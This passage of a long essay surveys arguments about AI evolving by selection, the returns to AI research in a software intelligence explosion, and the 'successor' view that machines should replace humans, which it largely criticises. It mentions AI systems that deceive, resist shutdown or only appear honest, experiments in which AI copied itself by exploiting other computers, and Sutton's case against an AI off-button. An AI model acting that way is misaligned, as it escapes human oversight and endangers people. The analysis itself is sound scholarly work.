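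His definition of selfishness is broader than his warning requires. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, a combine harvester that replaces farm workers is selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, extends the word to AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand. Selection will almost certainly favour AI that is selfish in this loose sense, because customers pay for automation. The dangerous cases are systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and the claim that selection will favour those needs separate evidence.

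One way to test the argument is to ask what varies, what AI systems inherit, and who selects them. Developers create variation by training different models and adapting them for different customers. Later systems inherit code, training data, methods and sometimes parameters from earlier ones. But laboratories also borrow ideas from rivals, so an AI can inherit from many systems at once, and engineers can replace half the design in a single step. So far, companies, customers and governments have done most of the selecting by keeping the systems they find useful.

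The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in support of his conditions, shows why it matters who selects. It divides the change in a trait's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait and w is the number of copies each individual leaves. Bars mark averages, cov measures how strongly the trait goes with leaving more copies, and E averages over the population. The cov term is selection, and the E term is any change between parent and offspring.

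Suppose half of 200 AI agents cut corners. Customers order 150 copies of the corner-cutters and 100 copies of the careful agents, so selection raises the share of corner-cutters from 50 to 60 percent. If the developers then find the problem and retrain 50 of the 150, the share falls to 40 percent. Random mutation in wild animals rarely pushes a trait in a useful direction, but developers can change AI agents deliberately, and those changes can be larger than the effect of selection and push the other way.

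The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply to Hendrycks along these lines. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's minimum conditions but argue that evolution is less Darwinian when lineages exchange parts freely, changes come in large leaps and intelligent designers steer the process. They think domestication is a better comparison than life in the wild, because breeders can select for obedience and against aggression. They think market competition alone doesn't change this. Airlines compete fiercely on price, for example, but passengers and regulators punish crashes, so competition hasn't made flying more dangerous.

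But breeders can also get traits they didn't choose. People who bred dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Dishonesty in an AI is also easier to hide than a plane crash, because a dishonest system might pass every test and do harm later. A narrower form of Hendrycks's argument therefore still holds, since developers who reward systems for appearing honest may keep some that are only good at appearing so.

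### From breeding to going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that superintelligent AI systems could pose a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive. Boudry takes evolution more seriously than the common argument that almost any goal gives an intelligent machine a reason to protect itself. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish creatures and works as well in computers as in living things.

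The remaining dispute is about how close AI is to evolving outside human control. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which humans control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which the environment determines which systems spread. Boudry replied that they had overstated how near the ecosystem scenario was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They also argue that even humans who control reproduction may miss rare but catastrophic failures, because they can judge complex systems only by their behavior.

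The copying experiments are worrying, but they aren't examples of evolution, as the three acknowledge. Selection can't act on a thousand identical copies. For AI to evolve in the wild, the copies would have to differ, pass on their differences, and keep finding computers to run on while the computers' owners tried to remove them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose testing deployed systems for this combination, which would be more useful than debating intuitions.

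Hendrycks expects AI to evolve through several generations in minutes. Small programs or instructions that an AI can rewrite may change that quickly, but the largest models take weeks or months to train. Even so, a laboratory that builds two new models a year produces fifty generations in the time humans take to produce one.

### How fast humans can change

Natural selection still acts on people, but slowly. If 1 percent of people carry a helpful gene variant, and its odds relative to the alternative rise by 5 percent each generation, the variant will take 94 generations, or about 2,350 years, to reach half the population. Selection can also go against what people value. In 2017, researchers in Iceland found that genetic variants linked to longer education had become slightly rarer over the twentieth century, because people who carried more of them had fewer children on average.

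Embryo selection could be faster. Parents who use in-vitro fertilisation often have several embryos, and some companies offer to rank them with a genetic score that tries to predict a trait from thousands of DNA variants. For intelligence test scores, the expected gain over an average embryo is roughly:

gain in points = i × √(R²/2) × 15

R² is the share of the differences between people that the score predicts, and 15 points is the test's standard deviation. Dividing by 2 accounts for siblings differing less than strangers. The value of i depends on the number of embryos and is 1.54 for ten.

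| Share of differences the score predicts | Expected gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7 points |
| 10% | 5.2 points |
| 50% | 11.5 points |

The bottom row assumes a far more accurate genetic score than anyone has. In 2014, Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the same figure, 11.5 points, for picking the best of ten embryos with a perfect understanding of the relevant genes. In 2019, a team led by the geneticist Shai Carmi put the realistic gain at about 2.5 points. Predictors have improved since then, but some embryos don't survive, and genetic scores partly reflect family background rather than biology. Even choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain by less than two-thirds.

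Gene editing is more precise, but it suits diseases with a single cause much better than traits like intelligence. In late 2023, regulators approved the first treatment based on the editing tool CRISPR, for inherited blood disorders. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with a rare metabolic disease, using an edit they designed for him in about six months. Neither treatment is meant to change the patient's eggs or sperm, so patients' children would not inherit the edits. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos that became children, the first born in 2018, and a court sent him to prison. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, most with a tiny effect, and nobody can safely edit hundreds of places in an embryo.

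Brain implants can change a living adult, without the need for a new generation. But few people have the kind that reads signals from the brain. In January 2026, Neuralink, the best-known company, reported 21 participants in its trials. Its implant has 1,024 electrodes, and its first user could control a cursor at about 8 bits per second. A speech implant described in 2023 let a paralysed woman communicate at 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. More than a million people have cochlear implants, but those only send sound signals to the brain.

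An ordinary mouse user manages roughly 10 bits per second, only slightly more than Neuralink's first user. Two neuroscientists estimated in 2024 that this is about the pace of deliberate human behaviour, from typing to playing Tetris. If they are right, a better connection alone won't make people think much faster. By comparison, Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card moves about 8 trillion bits per second between its processor and its memory.

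Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes are also far fewer than a full merger might need. Reaching one electrode for each of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells would take 26 doublings. In 2011, researchers found that the number of nerve cells scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years. At that pace, 26 doublings would take more than 180 years. Even if the number doubled every year, they would take until about 2052. A useful merger might need far fewer electrodes, but nobody knows how many.

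The dates people give for the singularity leave almost no time for biological change. A child conceived in December 2026 will be two at the end of 2029, Kurzweil's year for human-level AI, and three at the end of 2030, when Vinge's predicted window ends. She will turn 18 in 2045, Kurzweil's year for the singularity. Even if her parents choose the best of ten embryos, she will probably do only slightly better on tests than her siblings would have. If the singularity arrives on that schedule, almost all adults at the time will be people who are already alive, with the genes they have now. Anything that helps them keep up will have to be something adults can adopt, such as better software, an implant or a law.

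## 2017 to 2025: economists estimate the returns to research

Good's argument works only if each improvement in a machine makes the next one at least as easy, and he never argued that it would. Nobody can check this yet on machines that design their own successors, but there are records of how fast many other technologies improved and how much research that took. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared such records across industries, products and companies in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which they first circulated in late 2016.

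The four economists divided a technology's yearly growth rate by the number of people doing research on it, and called the result research productivity. If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2 percent a year, and fifty years later it takes 1,000 researchers to get the same 2 percent, research productivity has fallen to a tenth. Good headcounts are hard to find, so for the whole economy they estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers.

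Thorstad's figure of an eighteenfold rise in the research needed for each doubling comes from their best-known example, computer chips. For the United States as a whole, they looked at total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It grew by about 1.4 percent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by about 5 percent a year. Research productivity therefore halved roughly every 13 years.

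This counts against the step Good left out. In every field they examined, the next improvement was harder to get than the last.

Even so, a self-improving machine might not slow down. The number of chip researchers doubled about once a decade, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled five times. The return to research, measured as doublings in output per doubling of researchers, was therefore about 5. If every doubling in transistors had also doubled the number of researchers, as might happen with AI researchers that run on those chips, the extra researchers would have far outweighed the extra difficulty. For the whole economy, the return is only about 0.27. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but the return for chips is high enough for runaway growth, and the return for the economy is far too low.

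Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the 2017 version, asks why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark for "harder". If a team adds one tonne per hectare to crop yields every decade, going from 5 to 6 tonnes is a 20 percent gain and going from 10 to 11 is a 10 percent gain. By that benchmark, research productivity has halved, although the team still adds one tonne per decade. This is a fair complaint about the word "harder", but it doesn't affect the feedback loop, which depends only on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the work each doubling takes.

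### The growth equation, one term at a time

In 1995, Charles Jones, one of the four economists, published an equation that describes how research turns into progress. He wrote it for whole economies, but much of the recent work on self-improving AI uses a version of it.

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips. If a fixed team of researchers raised A by the same percentage every year, then:

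dA/dt = θ × A

The constant θ scales the rate of progress. Jones raised the number of researchers, L, to a power, λ, which is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress, but with λ = 0.6 it makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of λ, many of them from patent records. They range from 0.10 to 0.85, and most are below 0.5.

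The last term is rising difficulty, β. With β = 0.4, every doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that the same team can achieve by about 24 percent. The full equation is:

dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5, so efficiency doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of research effort.

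So far L has stood for people, whose numbers don't depend on A. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, C. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. As Ord shows, putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

The constant k combines θ and C. If p is above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if p is below 1, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Both p and r are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to determine whether A becomes infinite at a finite date.

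They are still different numbers, and the notation can be confusing because Ord uses r for the exponent, while most of the literature on AI software uses it for λ/β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 by the usual definition and 1.2 by Ord's.

The table shows how much depends on a small difference between λ and β. Efficiency starts at 1, computing power stays fixed and k is 0.693 a year, so all three curves start at the same pace.

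| Year | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 57 | 16 | 9.1 |
| 6 | about 7,400 | 64 | 21 |
| 7 | about 43 million | 128 | 30 |
| 7.2 | infinite | 147 | 32 |

After the first year, the three values are within about 10 percent of one another, so someone who measured AI software for a year, with the usual errors, could not tell which curve it was on. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the modeled value reaches infinity after about 7.2 years. Swapping the two numbers gives a 32-fold gain over the same period. The equation also assumes that each improvement is immediately available to the AI researchers, so it leaves out generation time.

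In the variants of Solomonoff's sum, r is about 1.7 if each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and exactly 1 if it takes twice as much.

### What the software record shows

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for several kinds of software. For four of them, they compared published rates of efficiency improvement with the number of people publishing papers on the subject.

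| Field | Efficiency doubled about every | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems), 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

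All four central estimates are above 1, but three of the ranges include values below 1. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson relied on the computer-vision range when they defended the singularity hypothesis.

The data behind the table are thin. Each estimate rests on a single average growth rate, which the three researchers combined with very broad starting assumptions that allowed r to be anything from about 0.03 to 37. The doubling time for logic-puzzle solvers, which produces the highest number in the table, is rougher still. The researchers derived it from a one-sentence claim in another paper's summary that progress in algorithms had mattered at least as much as progress in hardware, and from their own assumption that hardware doubles every two years.

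Their data on computer chess are much better. Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change by having versions play each other. Erdil and his co-authors had 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024, and a daily count of the tests. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in testing gives a return of 2.4. A full statistical fit gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the simple method overestimated the return by a factor of almost three.

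For computer vision, the simple method and the full one give nearly the same estimate, 1.45 and 1.44, probably because a single growth rate leaves the full method little to correct. If better data lowered that estimate as much as they lowered the one for chess, it would drop to about 0.5. The chess result shows how large an error can be, though there is no particular reason to expect the same error in both fields.

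Erdil and colleagues also reanalysed the figures for the American economy and got a return of about 0.25. But when they tested whether the number of researchers had affected productivity at all, they couldn't rule out zero effect. Most people will still reasonably believe that research raises productivity, because it produced inventions such as the jet engine and antibiotics, but that belief doesn't depend on these figures. The estimate of r is less certain than its two decimal places suggest.

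*GATE* (2025), a model of how automation might affect the economy, summarises the 2024 software estimates as a return of about 1.25. It lets the difficulty term vary roughly tenfold.

The best-known case for a return above 1 is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson. They estimate that AI software efficiency doubles about every six months, midway between estimates for training language models (eight months) and for running them (about four). They give most weight to the computer-vision return of 1.4 and report that an unpublished analysis by the research group Epoch AI suggests a value at least as high for language models. They also argue that efficiency measures leave out the most important kind of progress. For example, the training that turned a text predictor into a helpful assistant made the model far more useful but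 would hardly show up in a measure of how much computing it needs.

Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the computer-vision figure measures the cost of training a system, while the feedback loop in the equation depends on the cost of running one. They also cite a survey of algorithms of all kinds in which close to half the families had become basically no more efficient over several decades, at least on very large problems. Researchers tend to measure progress in fields that are progressing, so the fields in the table may have improved unusually fast.

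A second paper from the same organisation, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), uses a more detailed model but adds little independent support. Davidson and Houlden note that both papers draw heavily on the 2024 estimates. If those estimates are wrong, all the results that depend on them are wrong in the same direction.

Eth and Davidson also calculated how fast software would improve if its first doubling after full automation took a month. A runaway requires r to be above 1. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. With r = 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and just under 8, and the formula reaches infinity in less than three months.

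### Can researchers replace computing power?

The estimates so far count researchers or papers, but AI research also needs experiments, which run on chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for ten large experiments a week. If it replaces them with a million AI researchers, it can still run only ten large experiments a week. The AI researchers could choose those experiments more carefully, learn more from each result and run more small trials. The main dispute about whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion is over how much this would help.

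Economists describe it with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Taxis and drivers have an elasticity near zero, because a firm with ten cars gains nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift. Two brands of petrol have a very high one. The value 1 is the dividing line:

- Above 1, researchers can largely make up for a lack of chips. The loop can then keep going on a fixed stock of computing power if r is above 1.
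- At exactly 1, extra researchers always help, but each doubling of their number adds less than it would with extra chips.
- Below 1, progress reaches a maximum speed that no number of researchers can exceed.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, worked out the middle case. They first repeated the count of published papers for language models and got an even higher return than for computer vision, with the whole 90 percent range above 1. Then they replaced papers with figures from OpenAI after late 2022. Each year, spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold, staff grew about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency roughly tripled. They guessed that computing takes about two-thirds of the research budget. With that split, research inputs grew slightly faster than software efficiency, and r is about 0.96.

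That figure applies to a company that keeps adding both chips and people. In a software-only explosion, the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't. If the elasticity is 1 and computing accounts for two-thirds of research input, the effective return is a third of r. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates would then be below 1, including the one from papers.

Applying the same correction to the table of growth curves reduces a λ of 0.6 to 0.2. With β at 0.4, p falls from 1.2 to 0.8, so the curve that reaches 32 replaces the one that reached infinity after 7.2 years.

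The OpenAI estimate is sensitive to how fast software is improving. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer estimate that the efficiency of modern AI models improves about sixfold a year. Using that instead of a tripling raises the return from 0.96 to about 1.6, though the correction for computing still brings it down to about 0.5. The OpenAI estimate also leaves out research done outside the company. For example, language models use residual connections, which came from computer vision, but OpenAI's staff count includes none of the people who developed them. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has, so including it would raise the estimated return.

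If the elasticity is below 1, the maximum speed depends on how far below. Economists often use this formula for research input F, with computing power K and researchers L both starting at 1:

F = [s × K^ρ + (1 − s) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here s is computing's initial share of the research budget, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson considers ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The next table lists the maximum for other values.

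| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up if computing is half the budget | Maximum speed-up if computing is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 38 times |
| 1 or more | no maximum | no maximum |

Small changes in the elasticity greatly change the result, and Davidson quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Even a 30-fold speed-up would fit a year of software progress into 12 days.

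Estimates made in 2025 from the same records of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) fall on both sides of the threshold, depending on which experiments are assumed to matter. They are based on how each company divided its budget between staff and chips as the relative cost of the two changed from 2014 to 2024. If all computing counts equally, the elasticity is about 2.6, and researchers can replace chips quite easily. If research depends instead on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity is about zero, and researchers can hardly replace chips at all.

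The strength of the main reply to the bottleneck argument also depends on this assumption. Eth and Davidson point out that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. If small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models, the supply of experiments grows along with software efficiency, and most of the bottleneck disappears. But if developers have to test a method near full size, and they use each efficiency gain to build a larger model, the number of useful experiments may not rise at all.

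Ho and Whitfill propose settling the question with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They would also test how often improvements found in small models carry over to large ones. The proposals are sensible, but only a few companies have enough chips to run the largest tests.

They also object to the growth equation itself. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers might rise a thousandfold in a year. In the equation, an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress at once. In reality, they would have to wait for experiments to finish and make some discoveries before they could start on others.

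The equation also treats an improvement in AI quality as an increase in quantity. But an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely hold a conversation, would contribute almost nothing to research, while a single system with much better judgement might contribute a lot. Nobody has a reliable way to convert quality into quantity, so the true return could be higher or lower than the estimates.

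### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in the economy as a whole in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. His argument also depends on the elasticity of substitution, in this case between computers and ordinary inputs such as workers. If computers can easily replace workers and keep getting cheaper, machines produce a growing share of the economy's output. People can invest that output in more machines, and growth speeds up. If computers can't easily replace workers, the tasks that still need people limit growth.

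An approaching singularity of this kind should be visible in economic statistics. Productivity and wages should grow faster and faster. Capital, which includes machines and buildings, should grow faster than output, and its owners should receive a rising share of national income. Computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. Consumers should spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices are falling fastest. Otherwise, cheap computing becomes a small part of what people buy, and services with slow productivity growth, such as haircuts and nursing, hold back average growth.

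Most of the tests were negative. Neither productivity growth nor wage growth had accelerated, and there was little sign that spending was moving towards the fastest-improving goods. Two tests were positive, since capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in total capital were both rising. But they were rising so slowly that Nordhaus expected any crossing to be many decades away, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

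Nordhaus's data end before language models came into wide use, so they can't show the effects of those models. Economy-wide figures also lag behind changes in AI research. If AI research at one company ran thirty times faster for a year, productivity in hospitals, farms and building sites might not change until much later, when other firms had bought the new systems and reorganised their work around them. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that the long improvement in computing described by Kurzweil had not pushed the whole economy towards a singularity by the mid-2010s, but much weaker evidence about an explosion that begins with software in a few laboratories.

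## 2022 to 2026: should people welcome machine successors?

Economists can estimate how fast machines might improve, but whether people should want the result is a separate question. Some AI researchers and technology investors think people should want it, even if humans lose control of the future or disappear. They hold the successor view, that it would be acceptable or good for machine minds to take over from humans.

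The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early account of machine successors in *Mind Children* (1988). He compared intelligent robots to children who would work for their parents for a while and then seek their own fortunes as the parents faded away. He called this a genetic takeover, a term he borrowed from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. Cairns-Smith had suggested that the first living things stored information in clay crystals, and that DNA at first supported the clay and then replaced it. Moravec thought human knowledge had likewise begun by supporting human genes and would soon continue without them. He saw little chance of avoiding this, because a society that held back would lose out to those that didn't.

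He also imagined a way for people to join their machine successors. A robot surgeon would simulate a patient's brain in a computer, one thin layer at a time, and remove each layer once its simulation worked. Some later supporters of the successor view hope for something similar, while others hardly mention it.

### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

Google co-founder Larry Page may be the most powerful person to defend the view, but the evidence comes from other people's memories. The physicist Max Tegmark described one conversation in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats his recollection that, at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. In Tegmark's account, Page expected things to turn out well if people let digital minds go free.

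Musk told a harsher version under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he said that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and then called him a "speciesist". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk gave this insult as the reason OpenAI exists. The remark about extinction rests on Musk's word, and the story helped his case, since he was trying to persuade a jury that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

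The insult "speciesist" comes from the debate over animal rights. As the philosopher Peter Singer uses the word, a speciesist gives a being's interests less weight just because it belongs to another species. The argument applies well to machines, since if two minds feel the same pain, it is hard to see why one should matter less because it runs on silicon. But anyone who counts all interests equally also has to count those of 8.3 billion people, nearly all of whom want to go on living. People can refuse to give up their place to smarter machines without being prejudiced against them.

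### Effective accelerationism and the "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 among users who mostly hid their names. The best known, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord (2022) posted that July, bases the movement on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. The argument runs roughly as follows:

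1. Matter with a supply of energy rearranges itself so that it captures more of that energy and gives it off as heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Life is matter that does this and copies itself. Intelligence helps living things find more energy, and companies and markets do the same on a larger scale.
3. Physics therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations.
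4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.
5. Most usable energy lies beyond Earth, and intelligence will have to leave biological bodies behind to reach it.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies the first three steps as the core of the movement, but the third goes further than the physics does. England's work builds on a theorem that compares a process with the same process running backwards:

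P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

P is probability, ΔS is the entropy the process produces (roughly, how much it spreads energy out), and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that gives off a lot of heat is therefore very hard to undo, which is why smoke and ash don't turn back into a log. But the theorem compares a process only with its own reverse, so it doesn't imply that the more energy-hungry of two possible futures is more likely.

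England argues that matter driven by a steady supply of energy sometimes settles into forms suited to absorbing that energy. Those forms need not be intelligent. A newly surfaced car park absorbs about 95 percent of the sunlight that falls on it, more than a forest does, and turns it all into heat.

### Sutton's four steps and Faggella's "worthy successor"

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, received the Turing Award, the highest in his field, in 2025. That year he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that doesn't rely on thermodynamics:

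1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people disagree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will inevitably pass to AI or to humans whom AI has enhanced. The second and third steps seem likely, given enough time. The fourth is less certain. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, but the most intelligent humans rarely govern the rest, because power also depends on numbers, laws and property. The fourth step is most plausible if the gap in intelligence is very large and the machines seek power.

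Taking the first step doesn't make the outcome inevitable either. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has credibly presented a cloned child, even though no world government exists to forbid it. Human cloning promises far less profit than AI, so this example is only a modest reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable.

Sutton also places AI in a history of the universe with four great stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now designing intelligent machines. Parents can make an intelligent child without understanding intelligence, whereas engineers could understand a mind they designed and change it. He calls this shift to designed minds a major transition, in a looser sense than biologists use.

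He makes two main moral arguments. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He also compares AI systems to children, and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing.

If machines can suffer or have aims of their own, both comparisons are powerful. But a freed slave gains control over only his own life, and although parents can't switch off a grown son, the police can stop him from killing the neighbours. Patel made the related point in the interview that the Nazis were human, and that kinship with them would be no reason to hand them power. Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor and that people shouldn't feel entitled to the future because they were here first. That is a fair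 reason to be open to change, but Patel still wanted to know what kind of change to expect.

Dan Faggella sets a higher standard. The Center for Genetics and Society reprints part of a magazine report on his symposium, "Worthy Successor". He thinks AI developers should aim for a mind so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. In his view, it would have to be conscious and able to keep developing in new ways. He would not consider a machine worthy just because it won a war against humans.

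But if one person would gladly hand the future to machines and her neighbour refuses, Faggella's standard doesn't settle which of them decides. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told a symposium on the same theme that AI could remain just a tool.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says only a small number of people want AI to take over, but they hold very influential positions, according to Futurism. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation. An engineer who fears that her work could end humanity can ease the strain by deciding that this would be a good ending and that she is one of its heroes. This may well be true of some people, but a belief that comforts them could still be correct.

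### From "evolution leads there" to "it is good"

The successor view combines three claims: machines will inevitably take over, this would continue evolution, and it would be good. In *The future of AI*, the summary of a talk he gave in February, Sutton (2026) moves between them in one sentence, suggesting that people can see AI as an unavoidable new stage in the history of the universe, and that if they do, they should embrace it.

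Even if succession is inevitable, that is not a reason to welcome it. Death is inevitable, and people still pay doctors to delay it and make it less painful. If nobody can prevent succession, nobody needs to work for it either, and the only useful thing left to do is influence which version happens. Sutton himself says some versions would be bad.

The biologist T. H. Huxley examined the appeal to evolution in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He had defended Darwin for more than thirty years, but he objected to people who treated the struggle for existence as a moral guide. He argued that evolution produced both kind and cruel impulses, so the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. He also warned that "fittest" sounds like "best" but only means best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might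 be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley concluded that moral progress depends on fighting the "cosmic process" instead of imitating it.

Critics replied that he separated evolution from human kindness too sharply, since evolution also produced kindness. But this doesn't support the view that people should welcome machine successors, because if evolution produced both kindness and cruelty, people need some other standard to choose between them.

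The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a more general argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Someone who knows that a thing has any given natural property, such as being more evolved, can still sensibly ask whether the thing is good. If "good" meant "more evolved", the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore used this argument against the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who he thought had slipped from "more evolved" to "better" without giving a reason.

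Moore's test has a known weakness, since people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property, even if the word doesn't mean that. But chemists had evidence about water, while Jezos and bayeslord offer none that goodness is the same as capturing and using more energy. A reader's comment under their notes describes a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to feed younger living things. She would still want treatment even if the doctor were entirely right about the biology.

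A more careful supporter could argue that evolution's record makes it a good guide. It started with microbes and eventually produced friendship and music, so its next product may be better still. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* adds that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared new branches of the family tree.

People can be glad of that without owing machines the same favour. A woman whose grandparents met because of a war may be glad to be alive and still think the war was terrible. Evolution's record is also mixed. It produced wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive, and the people who judge that record are among those who benefited from it.

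### The successors' own lives

The best argument for the successor view is based on what makes a life good, not on evolution. On this argument, a life is good because of what happens in it, such as love, discovery or pleasure. None of these obviously requires a body made of cells, so machines might have all of them. Machines could also live much longer than people and in many more places, so a future full of machine minds could contain far more happiness than any human future. If so, a person who cares about happiness in general, and not just that of her own species, should want such minds to exist.

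This is a serious reason to create machine successors someday, but a much weaker reason to remove people. Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. If most energy lies beyond Earth, as e/acc stresses, the successors could leave the whole planet to humans and lose almost no energy. Conflict is more likely early on, while machines still depend on factories and power stations on Earth.

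The argument also fails if the machines aren't conscious, because a galaxy of busy factories with nobody to enjoy anything would contain no happiness. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an interview by Faggella, the astronomer Martin Rees says that whether humanity should step aside depends on the machines being conscious.

In 2023, 19 scientists and philosophers drew up a list of signs of consciousness from the main scientific theories. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate, though they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. The theories disagree, and some researchers think consciousness needs a living body. Asking a language model whether it is conscious doesn't help much, because it has learned from people's many descriptions of their feelings and could write similar ones whether or not it felt anything.

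Nick Bostrom argued in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) that even if the first successors were conscious, their descendants might not be. If people copied their minds into computers and competed for work, they might find it cheaper to hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs. Those who handed over the most would outcompete the rest, until the economy consisted of complex and highly intelligent systems that were not conscious.

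In a second scenario, consciousness might survive, but the things people enjoy would disappear. Bostrom suggested that humour, art and dancing may have evolved partly as hard-to-fake displays of health and intelligence. Machines could prove their quality with less effort by letting others test them, so minds that put no effort into play would have an advantage.

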